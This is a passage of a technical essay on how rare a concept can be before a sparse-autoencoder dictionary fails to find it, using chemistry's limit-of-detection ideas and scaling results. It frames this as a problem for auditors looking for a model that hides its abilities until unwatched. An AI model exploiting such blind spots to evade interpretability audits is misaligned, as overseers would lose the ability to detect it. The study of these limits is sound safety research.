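# Detection limits of sparse dictionaries for rare concepts and behaviours

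## Sparse dictionaries and the limit of detection

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions that researchers extract from a language model's internal activity, in the hope that each one stands for a single idea a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code. The usual tool for making one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few active units out of a very large set. Each learned unit is called a latent, and the size of the dictionary is the number of latents. Sparse dictionaries appeal to safety researchers partly because nobody has to decide beforehand which ideas the dictionary should contain.

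Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tends to hide its abilities until nobody is watching. She searches a dictionary for a latent that fires on that idea and finds none. The model may have no such tendency. But the dictionary may also be too small to have a latent for something so rare, the latent may exist but not fire on the text she used, or she may have seen it fire but mistaken it for something else.

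OpenAI has used searches of this kind. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes comparing a model before and after a problematic round of further training and picking out the latents whose activity differs most. Searches can also find what they look for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a latent in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet for biding one's time and hiding one's strength, which fires on passages about, for example, waiting years for the right moment to take revenge. They warn against reading much into this, because a model that represents the concept of lying does not necessarily lie.

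Searches that find nothing matter a lot for safety. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hoped that a full list of a model's features would make it easy to establish that "there is no 'deceptive behavior' feature". They added that this isn't quite the right claim, because any model that represents the world will also represent unsavoury behaviour, and that it would be better to show that such features play no part in particular computations. Establishing either claim requires a complete list of features, or at least a good idea of how incomplete the list is.

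### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that the model uses to represent something, whether or not any dictionary has found it. Many papers also call a dictionary's latents "features", which blurs the distinction, important here, between what the model uses and what a dictionary learns. A classic example of features comes from word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen", as it would be if gender and royalty each had a direction. When several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions,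 each weighted by its strength.

Researchers mostly can't read a model's features from individual neurons, because features rarely have a neuron to themselves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles.

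Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it began to store extra ones, with some interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. This matters for the auditor because a model therefore has room for a great many rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with only modest public presences, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably turn up far less than once in a million tokens.

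An SAE tries to undo the squeezing. Write x for the activation at one token. The encoder gives every latent *i* a strength:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector and cᵢ a learned offset. A latent fires when its strength is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent *i*, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the tokens of a large body of text:

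‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to how strongly each latent fires, so firing lowers the loss only when it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also scales with ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the latent's direction. Without this factor, the network could make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the firing strengths and lengthening the directions to match. The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest latents at each token.

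Sparsity also makes the problem solvable, because millions of strengths can be recovered from an activation with far fewer numbers only if nearly all of the strengths are zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents fired per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

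Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, and can name tens of individual streets in many of them, so it clearly has the concepts. Yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. A concept without its own latent can still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of others. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City, but an auditor looking for a New York City latent would not find one.

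### The limit of detection in chemistry

Chemists face the same problem as the auditor when a test for a pollutant or drug comes back negative. No instrument can measure down to zero, so a negative result means only that the amount is probably below some level, called the limit of detection, which the laboratory has to know. IUPAC (1997), the international union that standardises chemical terms, derives this limit from the smallest measure that an analyst can detect "with reasonable certainty for a given analytical procedure".

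The definition of the detection limit took a while to settle. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* describes a 1968 paper of the same name in which the radiochemist Lloyd Currie collected eight definitions and applied them to one simple measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1000.

Currie's remedy was to separate a rule for judging a result from a property of the method. The critical level is the reading above which the analyst declares the substance present. The detection limit is the true amount that the method can be relied on to detect, and an analyst can work it out before measuring anything. To see why they differ, take a blank, meaning a sample that contains none of the substance. Its readings still scatter, with some standard deviation σ. If the critical level lies 1.64σ above the blank's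 average, about 5% of blanks will exceed it by chance, and the analyst accepts that false-alarm rate. Now take a sample whose true signal lies exactly at the critical level. Its readings scatter evenly around that level, so the analyst misses it half the time. Cutting the misses to 5% requires a true signal another 1.64σ higher, at 3.29σ. Putting a number on the amount with a 10% relative uncertainty takes 10σ. (These figures assume that the blank is well characterised and that the scatter does not grow with the signal.)

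Clinical laboratories use a version that measures the scatter of weak samples instead of assuming it. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give the formulas:

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of a low-concentration sample

An older shortcut estimated the limit of detection as the mean of about 20 blanks plus two standard deviations, without testing any sample that contained the substance. Armbruster and Pry quote the complaint that such a limit "defines only the ability to measure nothing". They recommend 60 replicates for a manufacturer that establishes a limit and 20 for a laboratory that verifies it. If more than 5% of readings from a sample at the supposed limit of detection fall below the limit of blank, the limit is too low and the laboratory has to try again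 with a stronger sample.

Suppose a blood test's blanks average 2.0 units with a standard deviation of 1.0. The limit of blank is 2.0 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 3.6. If a weak sample has a standard deviation of 1.2, the limit of detection is 3.645 + 1.645 × 1.2, or about 5.6. When a patient's sample reads 3.0, the laboratory reports "not detected". That result is good evidence against a true concentration of 5.6 or more, but poor evidence against one of 3.6, which the test would miss about half the time.

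The limit of quantitation is the lowest concentration at which the test also meets a preset goal for bias and precision. It can equal the limit of detection but can't be lower. One common goal is a standard deviation of at most 20% of the reading. In the made-up test, if the standard deviation stays at 1.2 and there is no bias, this goal puts the limit of quantitation at 6.0 units, barely above the limit of detection. A 10% goal would raise it to 12 units.

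Some tests give only a yes or a no, so there are no readings to average. Laboratories instead prepare samples at several known concentrations, test each many times, and record the hit rate, the share that comes out positive. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the hit rates and find the concentration at which it reaches 95%. *Analytical Performance and Clinical Evaluation of a Fully Automated Multiplex RT-qPCR Platform*, on a test for infections of the nervous system, defines its limit this way. *Development and validation of a fast quantitative real-time PCR assay* reports hit rates for a test for African swine fever virus, with 96 samples at each concentration. The test was positive every time at 100 copies of viral DNA per reaction, 97.9% of the time at 10 copies, 92.7% at 5, 77.1% at 3 and 44.8% at 1. None of 48 blanks came out positive. The fitted curve reached 95% at 6.91 copies, with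 a confidence interval from 5.40 to 9.85.

If a reaction receives one copy on average and the copies land at random, about 37% of reactions will contain no copy, so even a perfect test would detect the target in only 63%. The measured 44.8% at the bottom of that curve suggests that the test also misses some copies that are present. The hit rate alone does not separate misses caused by empty reactions from those caused by a weak test.

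### From concentration to concept frequency

Applying this vocabulary to dictionaries is an analogy borrowed from another field. Most of the terms carry over without much strain.

| In the laboratory | In a dictionary search |
|---|---|
| Substance | Concept |
| Concentration | Concept frequency: how often the concept occurs per token of the dictionary's training text |
| Instrument and procedure | The dictionary plus the search procedure |
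| Blank | A sample that certainly lacks what the search is for |
| Hit rate | Share of concepts at a given frequency that the search finds |
| Limit of detection | f95: the lowest concept frequency at which a stated search succeeds 95% of the time, at a stated false-alarm rate |
| Limit of quantitation | The frequency above which a latent's firings give a usable estimate of how often the concept occurs |

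A dictionary's detection limit depends on how it is searched, so the search has to count as part of the instrument, just as IUPAC defines the limit for a given procedure. To decide whether a dictionary covered a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase that names it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from the text it fires on, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. Someone who skimmed a list of explanations instead of starting from a well-chosen phrase would probably find fewer concepts in the same dictionary.

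Blanks are harder to obtain than in chemistry, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) offers one kind of substitute by subtracting an untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score.

The analogy is weaker on two points. A chemist can run the same weak sample 60 times, but a finished dictionary either has a latent for a given concept, such as a borough, or doesn't. Its hit rate therefore has to be measured across many concepts of similar frequency, and it transfers to a new concept only if that concept behaves like the ones tested. Concentration also corresponds to two quantities: the concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text, which affects whether a latent exists, and its frequency in the text the auditor searches, which affects whether the latent gets a chance to fire. The two frequencies can be very different.

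A concept therefore has to survive three steps before anyone finds it:

P(found) = P(a latent exists) × P(it fires on the searched text, given that it exists) × P(someone recognises it, given that it fires)

The multiplication does not assume independence, because each probability is conditional on the step before. It leaves out the New York City case, where several broader latents jointly represent the concept.

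Suppose half of all concepts that occur once per million tokens in the searched text have a latent. An auditor searches two million tokens for one such concept, and its latent, if it exists, has a recall of 75%, meaning that it fires on 75% of the concept's occurrences. She can then expect 1.5 firings if the latent exists, and if occurrences fall at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. If she has a 90% chance of recognising the latent once it has fired, the whole search succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.78 × 0.9, about 35%. Searching four times as much text raises the chance of a firing to nearly 100% but the total only to 45%, because more text does not help when the concept has no latent. For a 95% success rate, each of the three steps would have to succeed about 98% of the time if all were equally reliable.

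Suppose the auditor's search never raises false alarms, and she initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model represents the concept. If a search with a 35% success rate finds nothing, she should lower that chance to 6.7%. With a 95% success rate, she should lower it to about 0.5%. Even then, she would have learned only about the concept, and would need a separate inference to draw conclusions about the model's behaviour.

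No published sparse dictionary appears to come with a limit of detection. Makers of medical tests have a standard for estimating such limits and verifying manufacturers' claims about them, CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures*. Currie, in *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data*, calls these limits fundamental performance characteristics that are vital for planning experiments.

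Templeton and colleagues come closest to measuring a detection limit. For each of their dictionaries, they measured f50, the concept frequency at which the dictionary has a matching latent half of the time. It was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire on a large sample of text. f50 corresponds to the critical level in chemistry, where a substance is detected half of the time, so f95 must be higher. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a latent fires on text that matches its description, since it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they showed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and they left further measurement to future work.

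## The measured link between concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues measured f50 in a test that began with the question of whether there is a latent for every major city in the world. They picked four categories of concept (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They chose concepts that one word can name without much ambiguity and that range from very common to very rare. The elements, for example, include gold, which people write about often, and praseodymium, which they rarely mention.

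They estimated how often each concept occurs by counting the places where its name appeared, with a space on each side, in text similar to the dictionaries' training text. They used the five-latent procedure from the Feynman example to decide whether a dictionary covered the concept. The human judge accepted a latent if its explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent fires on. The explanation "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but the same explanation with "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. They say most cases were much clearer.

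Dictionaries almost always had a latent for each chemical element that appears often in the text, and had none for those that appear rarely or never. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. For any one dictionary, latents began to appear at roughly the same frequency in all four categories. Because the categories include things as different as fruits and chemical elements, this is decent evidence that frequency sets the threshold, at least among things with names.

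### One divided by the number of alive latents

The earlier rule that f50 lies slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents held for all three dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, and the share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size. The alive counts and the last column below are calculated from the sizes and dead shares they report.

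| Latents trained | Dead share | Alive latents | 1 / alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens long, so a concept at the smallest dictionary's threshold appears about once in every eight novels, and a concept at the largest dictionary's threshold appears about once in every ninety novels.

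The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower because many of its latents are dead. The loss was greatest in the last step, where eight times as many latents lowered the threshold by a factor of only 4.3. Templeton and colleagues expect better training procedures to reduce the share of dead latents. If every latent in the largest dictionary had been alive, its threshold under the rule would be near 3 × 10⁻⁸.

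The count of alive latents has its own detection limit, because it depends on how much text is checked. A latent that fires on one token in 11.7 million has about a 43% chance of staying silent throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, and would then be counted as dead even though it works. Some of the 65% of latents counted as dead may be of this kind. The effect is probably smaller than 43% suggests, since a latent for a city may fire on several tokens around each mention, and it could shift the rule by at most a factor of 2.9, even if every dead latent worked. Sample size matters most for rare latents, which are the ones at issue here.

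Templeton and colleagues then multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents in the dictionary and plotted the share of concepts with a latent against this product. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, so the chance that a concept has a latent seems to depend mostly on the product. For example, a concept that occurs once per million tokens would have about the same chance in a dictionary with a million alive latents as a concept ten times rarer would have in a dictionary with ten million.

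The shared curve resembles a sigmoid in log frequency, meaning an S-shape on an axis where each tenfold change in frequency takes up the same distance. The paper describes the shape but gives no equation for it. How steep the S is matters a great deal to the auditor, who wants to know where the dictionary becomes reliable. One common form for such a curve is

P(latent exists) = 1 / (1 + (f50 / f)ᵏ)

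where f is the concept frequency and k sets the steepness. P reaches 95% when f is 19^(1/k) times f50. With k = 2, that is 4.4 times f50, and with k = 1 it is 19 times. For the largest dictionary, with f50 near 8 × 10⁻⁸, these two values of k would put the 95% point at about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the second case, the 34-million-latent dictionary would become reliable only at frequencies above the *50%* threshold of the dictionary with one million. Both values of k are made up for illustration, and this 95% point covers only the first of the three steps in a search.

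### Reaching rarer concepts

Templeton and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the curve. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary should need about a billion alive latents to have one that represents only that concept. That is roughly 85 times as many as their largest dictionary had. If the share of alive latents stayed at 35%, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion latents in total.

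More latents probably also need more text. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a concept has to appear some fixed number of times in the training text before a dictionary learns a latent for it, the text required grows in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps, which sets the amount of text, so 85 times more latents on 85 times more text would take about 7,000 times as much compute. Their sweeps suggest that the real trade-off may be a bit more favourable, because the ideal number of latents rose somewhat faster than the ideal number of training steps as the compute budget grew. But those sweeps minimised the training loss, which is only a proxy for whether any given rare concept gets a latent.

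The rule also assumes that additional latents continue to represent new concepts. Many do. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest. Others only subdivide concepts that a smaller dictionary already represents. For example, a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

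*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how large dictionaries could find far fewer rare features than their size suggests. Some features may vary along a continuum, like positions on a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its training loss slightly by using more and more latents to cover such a feature. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind took most of the latents, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. If real dictionaries behaved like this, a billion alive latents would be far too few to find a once-in-a-billion concept.

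Michaud and colleagues do not know whether latents pile up in real dictionaries. They did not pile up in small dictionaries trained on toy features whose strength also varied. The overlap of the three curves for Claude 3 Sonnet is some further evidence against a pile-up, at least up to 12 million alive latents. If a pile-up got worse with size, the largest dictionary's threshold would be well above one divided by its number of alive latents, and its curve would have drifted away from the other two. The overlap is only weak evidence about a dictionary 85 times larger.

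### What the dictionaries missed

Even in the largest dictionary, the search found latents for only about 60% of the 32 London boroughs, leaving about 13 without one. If boroughs follow the same curve as cities and elements, a typical borough would be just above f50, at around one mention per 10 million tokens. This is a guess, because Templeton and colleagues do not report how often each borough comes up, and several borough names, such as Barking, have other meanings that would distort a simple count.

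Boroughs are also fairly prominent places, and each street that Claude 3 Sonnet can name is presumably much rarer in text than the borough it runs through. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, used this kind of observation to make a rough estimate in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes. A dictionary with about 13 million working latents (about 12 million by the paper's own figure) had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude also has information about small coffee shops in the city and which streets cross. Olah supposes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. That suggests there are at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, and probably more, with the additional ones correspondingly rarer.

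A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion, so under the 1/N rule a dictionary would need a threshold below 10⁻⁹ to reach these undiscovered features. Olah calls them a kind of dark matter and thinks they could be the vast majority of features in a model. He also gives the example of people. Claude knew who he was, but the team was a long way from finding a Chris Olah latent. Models may also have features that only recall one memorised passage, and those could be rarer still. He writes that without a large gain in efficiency, it may be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency.

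Olah adds that such features matter less because they are uncommon. That is fair if the goal is to explain most of what a model does on most text. It is much less reassuring to an auditor, who may care about a behaviour because of the consequences of a single occurrence.

The weak point in the estimate is its assumption that the model has a feature for each thing it knows about. Claude can answer questions about a coffee shop, but it may not have a direction reserved for that shop. It might represent the shop through several broader features at once, as in the New York City example, or look the answer up in a way that leaves no clean direction.

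*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this second possibility. The paper studies factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, and tests whether a single linear map can take the model's activation for the subject to its activation for the answer. Its main score is the share of cases in which using this map to edit the subject's activation switches the model's answer to the intended one. For stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times per pair in the training text, the score was 44%. The model, OLMo-7B, still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few worked examples, so it could recall a rare fact without representing the relation in one consistent linear way. A relation between things is different from a dictionary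 latent for a star, but the finding suggests that a count of what a model knows may be an unreliable guide to how many latents are missing.

Templeton and colleagues give no estimate of the total number of features, and say they don't know how they could tell if they had found them all. They think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of a full set, even within the one layer they studied. They say that finding every feature in every layer with their current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. They call this untenable and ask for much more efficient algorithms.

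### How far the measurement can be trusted

The frequency counts include some false matches and miss some true mentions. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a search for "lead" between two spaces also picks up the verb. The search also misses names followed by a comma or a full stop, and mentions in other languages, although many latents fire on the same concept in several languages. If it caught only half of the true mentions, the real threshold would be twice as high as the reported one. That would not change the comparison between dictionaries much, because all three use the same counts. It would change how close f50 is to one divided by the number of alive latents, so the close match may partly be an accident of counting.

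The number of concepts also limits the precision. In a set of one or two hundred concepts that range from very common to very rare, few are near the threshold. If a category had 30 concepts near the threshold and half of them had latents, the standard error of that proportion would be about 9 percentage points. Pooling the four categories would roughly halve this error.

The matching rule could also overstate coverage, because it accepts latents that represent only part of a concept. It could understate coverage too, because it misses some latents that rank below the top five on the last token or that Claude 3 Sonnet explains poorly. Larger dictionaries might also find more matches by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, which studies image models, reports that scores for matching latents to concepts rose steadily with dictionary size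 even for untrained SAEs. The Claude experiment has no such control. Its rule is less prone to chance matches, since the judge sees five candidates whatever the dictionary size and has to find the concept in a written explanation. Chance matches probably account for little of the trend, but running the same procedure on an untrained dictionary would show how much.

A bigger limitation for safety is that every concept in the test has a one-word name. A behaviour such as hiding an ability until nobody is watching has no single word we could search for to count how often text depicts it, and no obvious phrase whose last token should activate the right latent. The curve might hold for such concepts too, but nobody can check until there is a way to count them. The measurement also comes from the middle layer of a single model, and a concept that the model represents mostly in other layers would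 show up less often in the activations the dictionary is trained on than in the text.

Templeton and colleagues also question which frequency matters, a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data or in the model's. They trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own training data, so a concept that was rare for the dictionary was also rare for the model. When the dictionary had no latent for an obscure element, the experiment can't show whether the dictionary saw too few examples or the model never formed a direction for that element.

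The results of Merullo and colleagues help a little here, because they looked only at the model. They counted how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text of three open models, and found that good linear maps reliably formed once the average count for a relation passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Reaching the count early or late in training made no difference. So frequency in the model's own training matters for whether some linear structure exists.

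At these frequencies, though, the model's training data probably contained plenty of examples. Anthropic has not said how much text Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on, but if it was a trillion tokens, half of OLMo-7B's total, a concept at the largest dictionary's threshold would have appeared about 85,000 times, more than 20 times the highest of the three counts. The comparison is loose, since a relation between two names is different from a name. Still, it suggests that the dictionary's size was the limit, and that the model had directions for many concepts below the threshold. The London boroughs also support this explanation. An experiment to settle the question would train dictionaries on text in which some concepts are much rarer or more common than in the model's own training data.

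### Replications

No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment on another model, so the 1/N rule comes from three dictionaries, all trained by one team on the same layer of the same model. The claim that larger dictionaries recover rarer concepts is now standard background, but it still rests largely on Anthropic's work. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites Anthropic's papers from 2023 and 2024 for the claim, and tests its own method for learning rare features on synthetic data.

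Related results on smaller models fit the general picture but don't test the curve. For example, a dictionary in the image study learned no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which appear in very few of the bird photographs. Other work complicates the picture. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested how well the best single latent in GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes predicts the presence of a known concept. Across eight benchmark datasets, the link between dictionary size and accuracy was complex and varied by dataset. The test did not sort concepts by rarity, and a latent can exist and still predict poorly, so the results don't show which rare concepts get a latent. They do show that a larger dictionary is not automatically better at picking out a known concept. Rare latents may also be less dependable once they exist. In *Active Budget Can Kill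 Sensitivity* (2026), the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 fell as dictionary size grew.

Chance also affects which rare concepts get a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M that differ only in their random initialization. With nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the others. Latents found in all nine fired most often, and those found in only one fired least often. If the same holds for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary's f50 would be fairly stable between training runs, but which concepts near that frequency have latents would change. An auditor who learned that a dictionary covers half of all concepts at some frequency could then not assume that a second dictionary of the same size misses the same half.

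A replication could use public dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes sets for two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, in six sizes from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. If nearly all of these latents are alive, the rule predicts an f50 of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest size and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. Concepts this common are easy to count, since even one at the lower frequency would appear about 40 times in 20 million tokens. OLMo would allow a stricter test because its training text is open. Merullo and colleagues counted about 10,000 names across all 2 trillion tokens of that text in roughly a day, using 900 processors, so a study of OLMo dictionaries could use exact counts from the model's training text.

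## Why common features get latents before rare ones

A sparse autoencoder is trained to lower a loss averaged over tokens, not to represent as many concepts as possible. A latent that helps on one token in a thousand therefore lowers the average loss a thousand times as much as one that helps equally on one token in a million. Features should get latents in order of how much each latent lowers the average loss, which depends on both how often the latent helps and how much it helps each time.

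### What one latent saves

Take a feature that is present on a share p of tokens, always with strength a, and whose direction is at right angles to all the others. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction misses it completely, which adds a² to the loss on each of those tokens. Now add a latent that points in the feature's direction, has length one, and fires with strength s whenever the feature is present. The loss on those tokens becomes

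(a − s)² + λs

The slope of this expression in s is −2(a − s) + λ, which is zero at s = a − λ/2. The latent fires a little too weakly, because firing has a cost. Putting this value back in gives a loss of λ²/4 + λ(a − λ/2), or λa − λ²/4. The saving on each of those tokens is a² minus this amount, and a² − λa + λ²/4 is a perfect square. Averaged over all tokens, the latent saves

p(a − λ/2)²

If a is below λ/2, the best firing strength is zero. A feature that faint is not worth a latent, however common it is.

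The best strength does not depend on p, because p multiplies both the error and the penalty. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* makes this point with a similar one-feature example and tests it on the small model Pythia-70m. The reconstructions were too short, as the example predicts, at 84% to 89% of the original length in five of the six layers. But frequent latents needed more correction than rare ones, which the formula does not predict. The formula is therefore a rough guide to the size of a saving, though errors this size matter little when frequencies range over many powers of ten.

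The λ/2 threshold can be fairly high. Anthropic's April 2024 notes recommended λ = 5 for activations scaled so that their typical length is the square root of their number of dimensions, and Templeton and colleagues used the same value. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, the typical length would be 48, and a feature with a strength below 2.5, about 5% of that, would never get a latent. In a four-layer model in Anthropic's notes, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of latents firing per token from 82 to 9 but increased the normalised reconstruction error from 0.10 to 0.25.

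### When a rarer feature wins

Suppose λ = 2, and one feature occurs once per million tokens with strength 2, while another occurs once per ten million tokens with strength 6. A latent for the more common feature reduces the average loss per token by 10⁻⁶ × (2 − 1)², or 10⁻⁶. A latent for the rarer one reduces it by 10⁻⁷ × (6 − 1)², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the dictionary has one latent left, the rarer feature should get it.

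The detection limit therefore depends on a feature's strength as well as its frequency. If a dictionary has latents for every feature that would lower the average loss by more than some cutoff c, the threshold frequency for a feature of strength a is c/(a − λ/2)². At λ = 5, the threshold frequency for a feature of strength 5 is nine times that for a feature of strength 10.

Differences in how strongly the model represents concepts probably explain part of the S-shape in the Claude 3 Sonnet results. Among concepts of equal frequency, some may be strong enough to get latents while others are not, and the faint ones raise the frequency at which 95% of concepts are covered. Templeton and colleagues sorted concepts only by frequency, so we can't tell from their curve how much of its width comes from strength. The tendency an auditor is looking for could have a latent at a frequency well below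 f50 if the model represents it strongly whenever it comes up, and could lack one even at a high frequency if the model represents it faintly.

### One latent for each of the N commonest features

Michaud and colleagues turn this competition into a model of a whole dictionary, which they adapt from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). They assume that features lie at right angles to one another and that each latent serves only one feature. The average loss is then a sum over features:

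Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the frequency of feature *i*, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when the feature is present. The nᵢ must add up to N, the dictionary size.

In the simplest case, all features have the same strength whenever they are present. The first latent for a feature lowers its loss from 1 to λ, where λ is below 1, and further latents don't lower it any more. The best dictionary of N latents therefore gives one to each of the N most common features. This matches what Templeton and colleagues observed, with common features getting latents before rare ones.

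The model also accounts for how loss falls as dictionaries grow. Suppose features are ranked from most to least common, and the frequency of the feature at rank i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A dictionary with N latents then misses the features ranked after N, whose frequencies add up to an amount proportional to N^(−α). The part of the loss that more latents can still remove shrinks at the same rate. With α = 0.5, a dictionary ten times larger would cut it by a factor of about three.

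Trained dictionaries favour common features, but they don't represent all of them before representing rarer ones. *Position* (2025) reports an experiment in which dictionaries with only 80 latents were trained on ten groups of 80 artificial features, some groups far more common than others. Under the discrete model, all 80 latents would go to the most common group. In the trained dictionaries, each group's share of the latents was proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4, or about 38 latents for the most common group and one or two for the rarest. About half of the most common features therefore had no latent, even though some rare features did.

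### Zipf's law and the 1/N rule

The 1/N rule depends on this order and on how quickly features become rarer. Words follow Zipf's law, which *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) describes as nearly universal across languages. Under this law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common word occurs about ten times as often as the ten-thousandth. If features follow the same law, the Nth most common feature has frequency C/N for some constant C. A dictionary that learns the N most common features then has a frequency threshold of C/N.

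Zipf's law explains why the threshold would be proportional to 1/N, but not why the constant C should be close to one. Up to 300 of the largest Claude dictionary's 11.7 million alive latents fire on each token, so C would be as high as 18 if their frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly. The measured value is slightly below one. Part of the gap may arise because a feature can be active on several tokens around each counted mention.

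Rare words also depart from the simple law. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites measurements in many languages that, converted to ranks, show frequency falling roughly as 1/rank among common words and as 1/rank^1.4 among rare ones. The rare-word measurements cover frequencies from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, a range that includes the thresholds of all three Claude dictionaries. If features had the same distribution and each latent represented a different feature, the largest dictionary's threshold would be about 32 times lower than the smallest's, compared with about 11 times lower under the 1/N rule.

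Features are not words, and a threefold discrepancy might be hard to see with few concepts near the threshold. Another possible explanation is that many of the additional latents do not represent new features.

### Tiling a manifold

So far we have treated each feature as a single direction. Some features instead vary along a continuum, and researchers call these feature manifolds. The days of the week, for example, may lie around a circle. A few latents are enough to reconstruct every point on such a circle, but adding more still helps because of the sparsity penalty.

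Suppose four latents point up, down, left and right. A point on the circle midway between up and right needs a strength of 0.71 from each of those two, or 1.41 in total. A latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1, which would lower the sparsity penalty by almost a third. (These figures leave out the shrinkage by λ/2.) Further latents can each cover a narrower slice of the circle, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling, but each one helps less than the one before. When they trained small dictionaries on a circle, the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

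Now let the loss for every feature fall as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents it has. One more latent on feature *i* saves about

β pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β))

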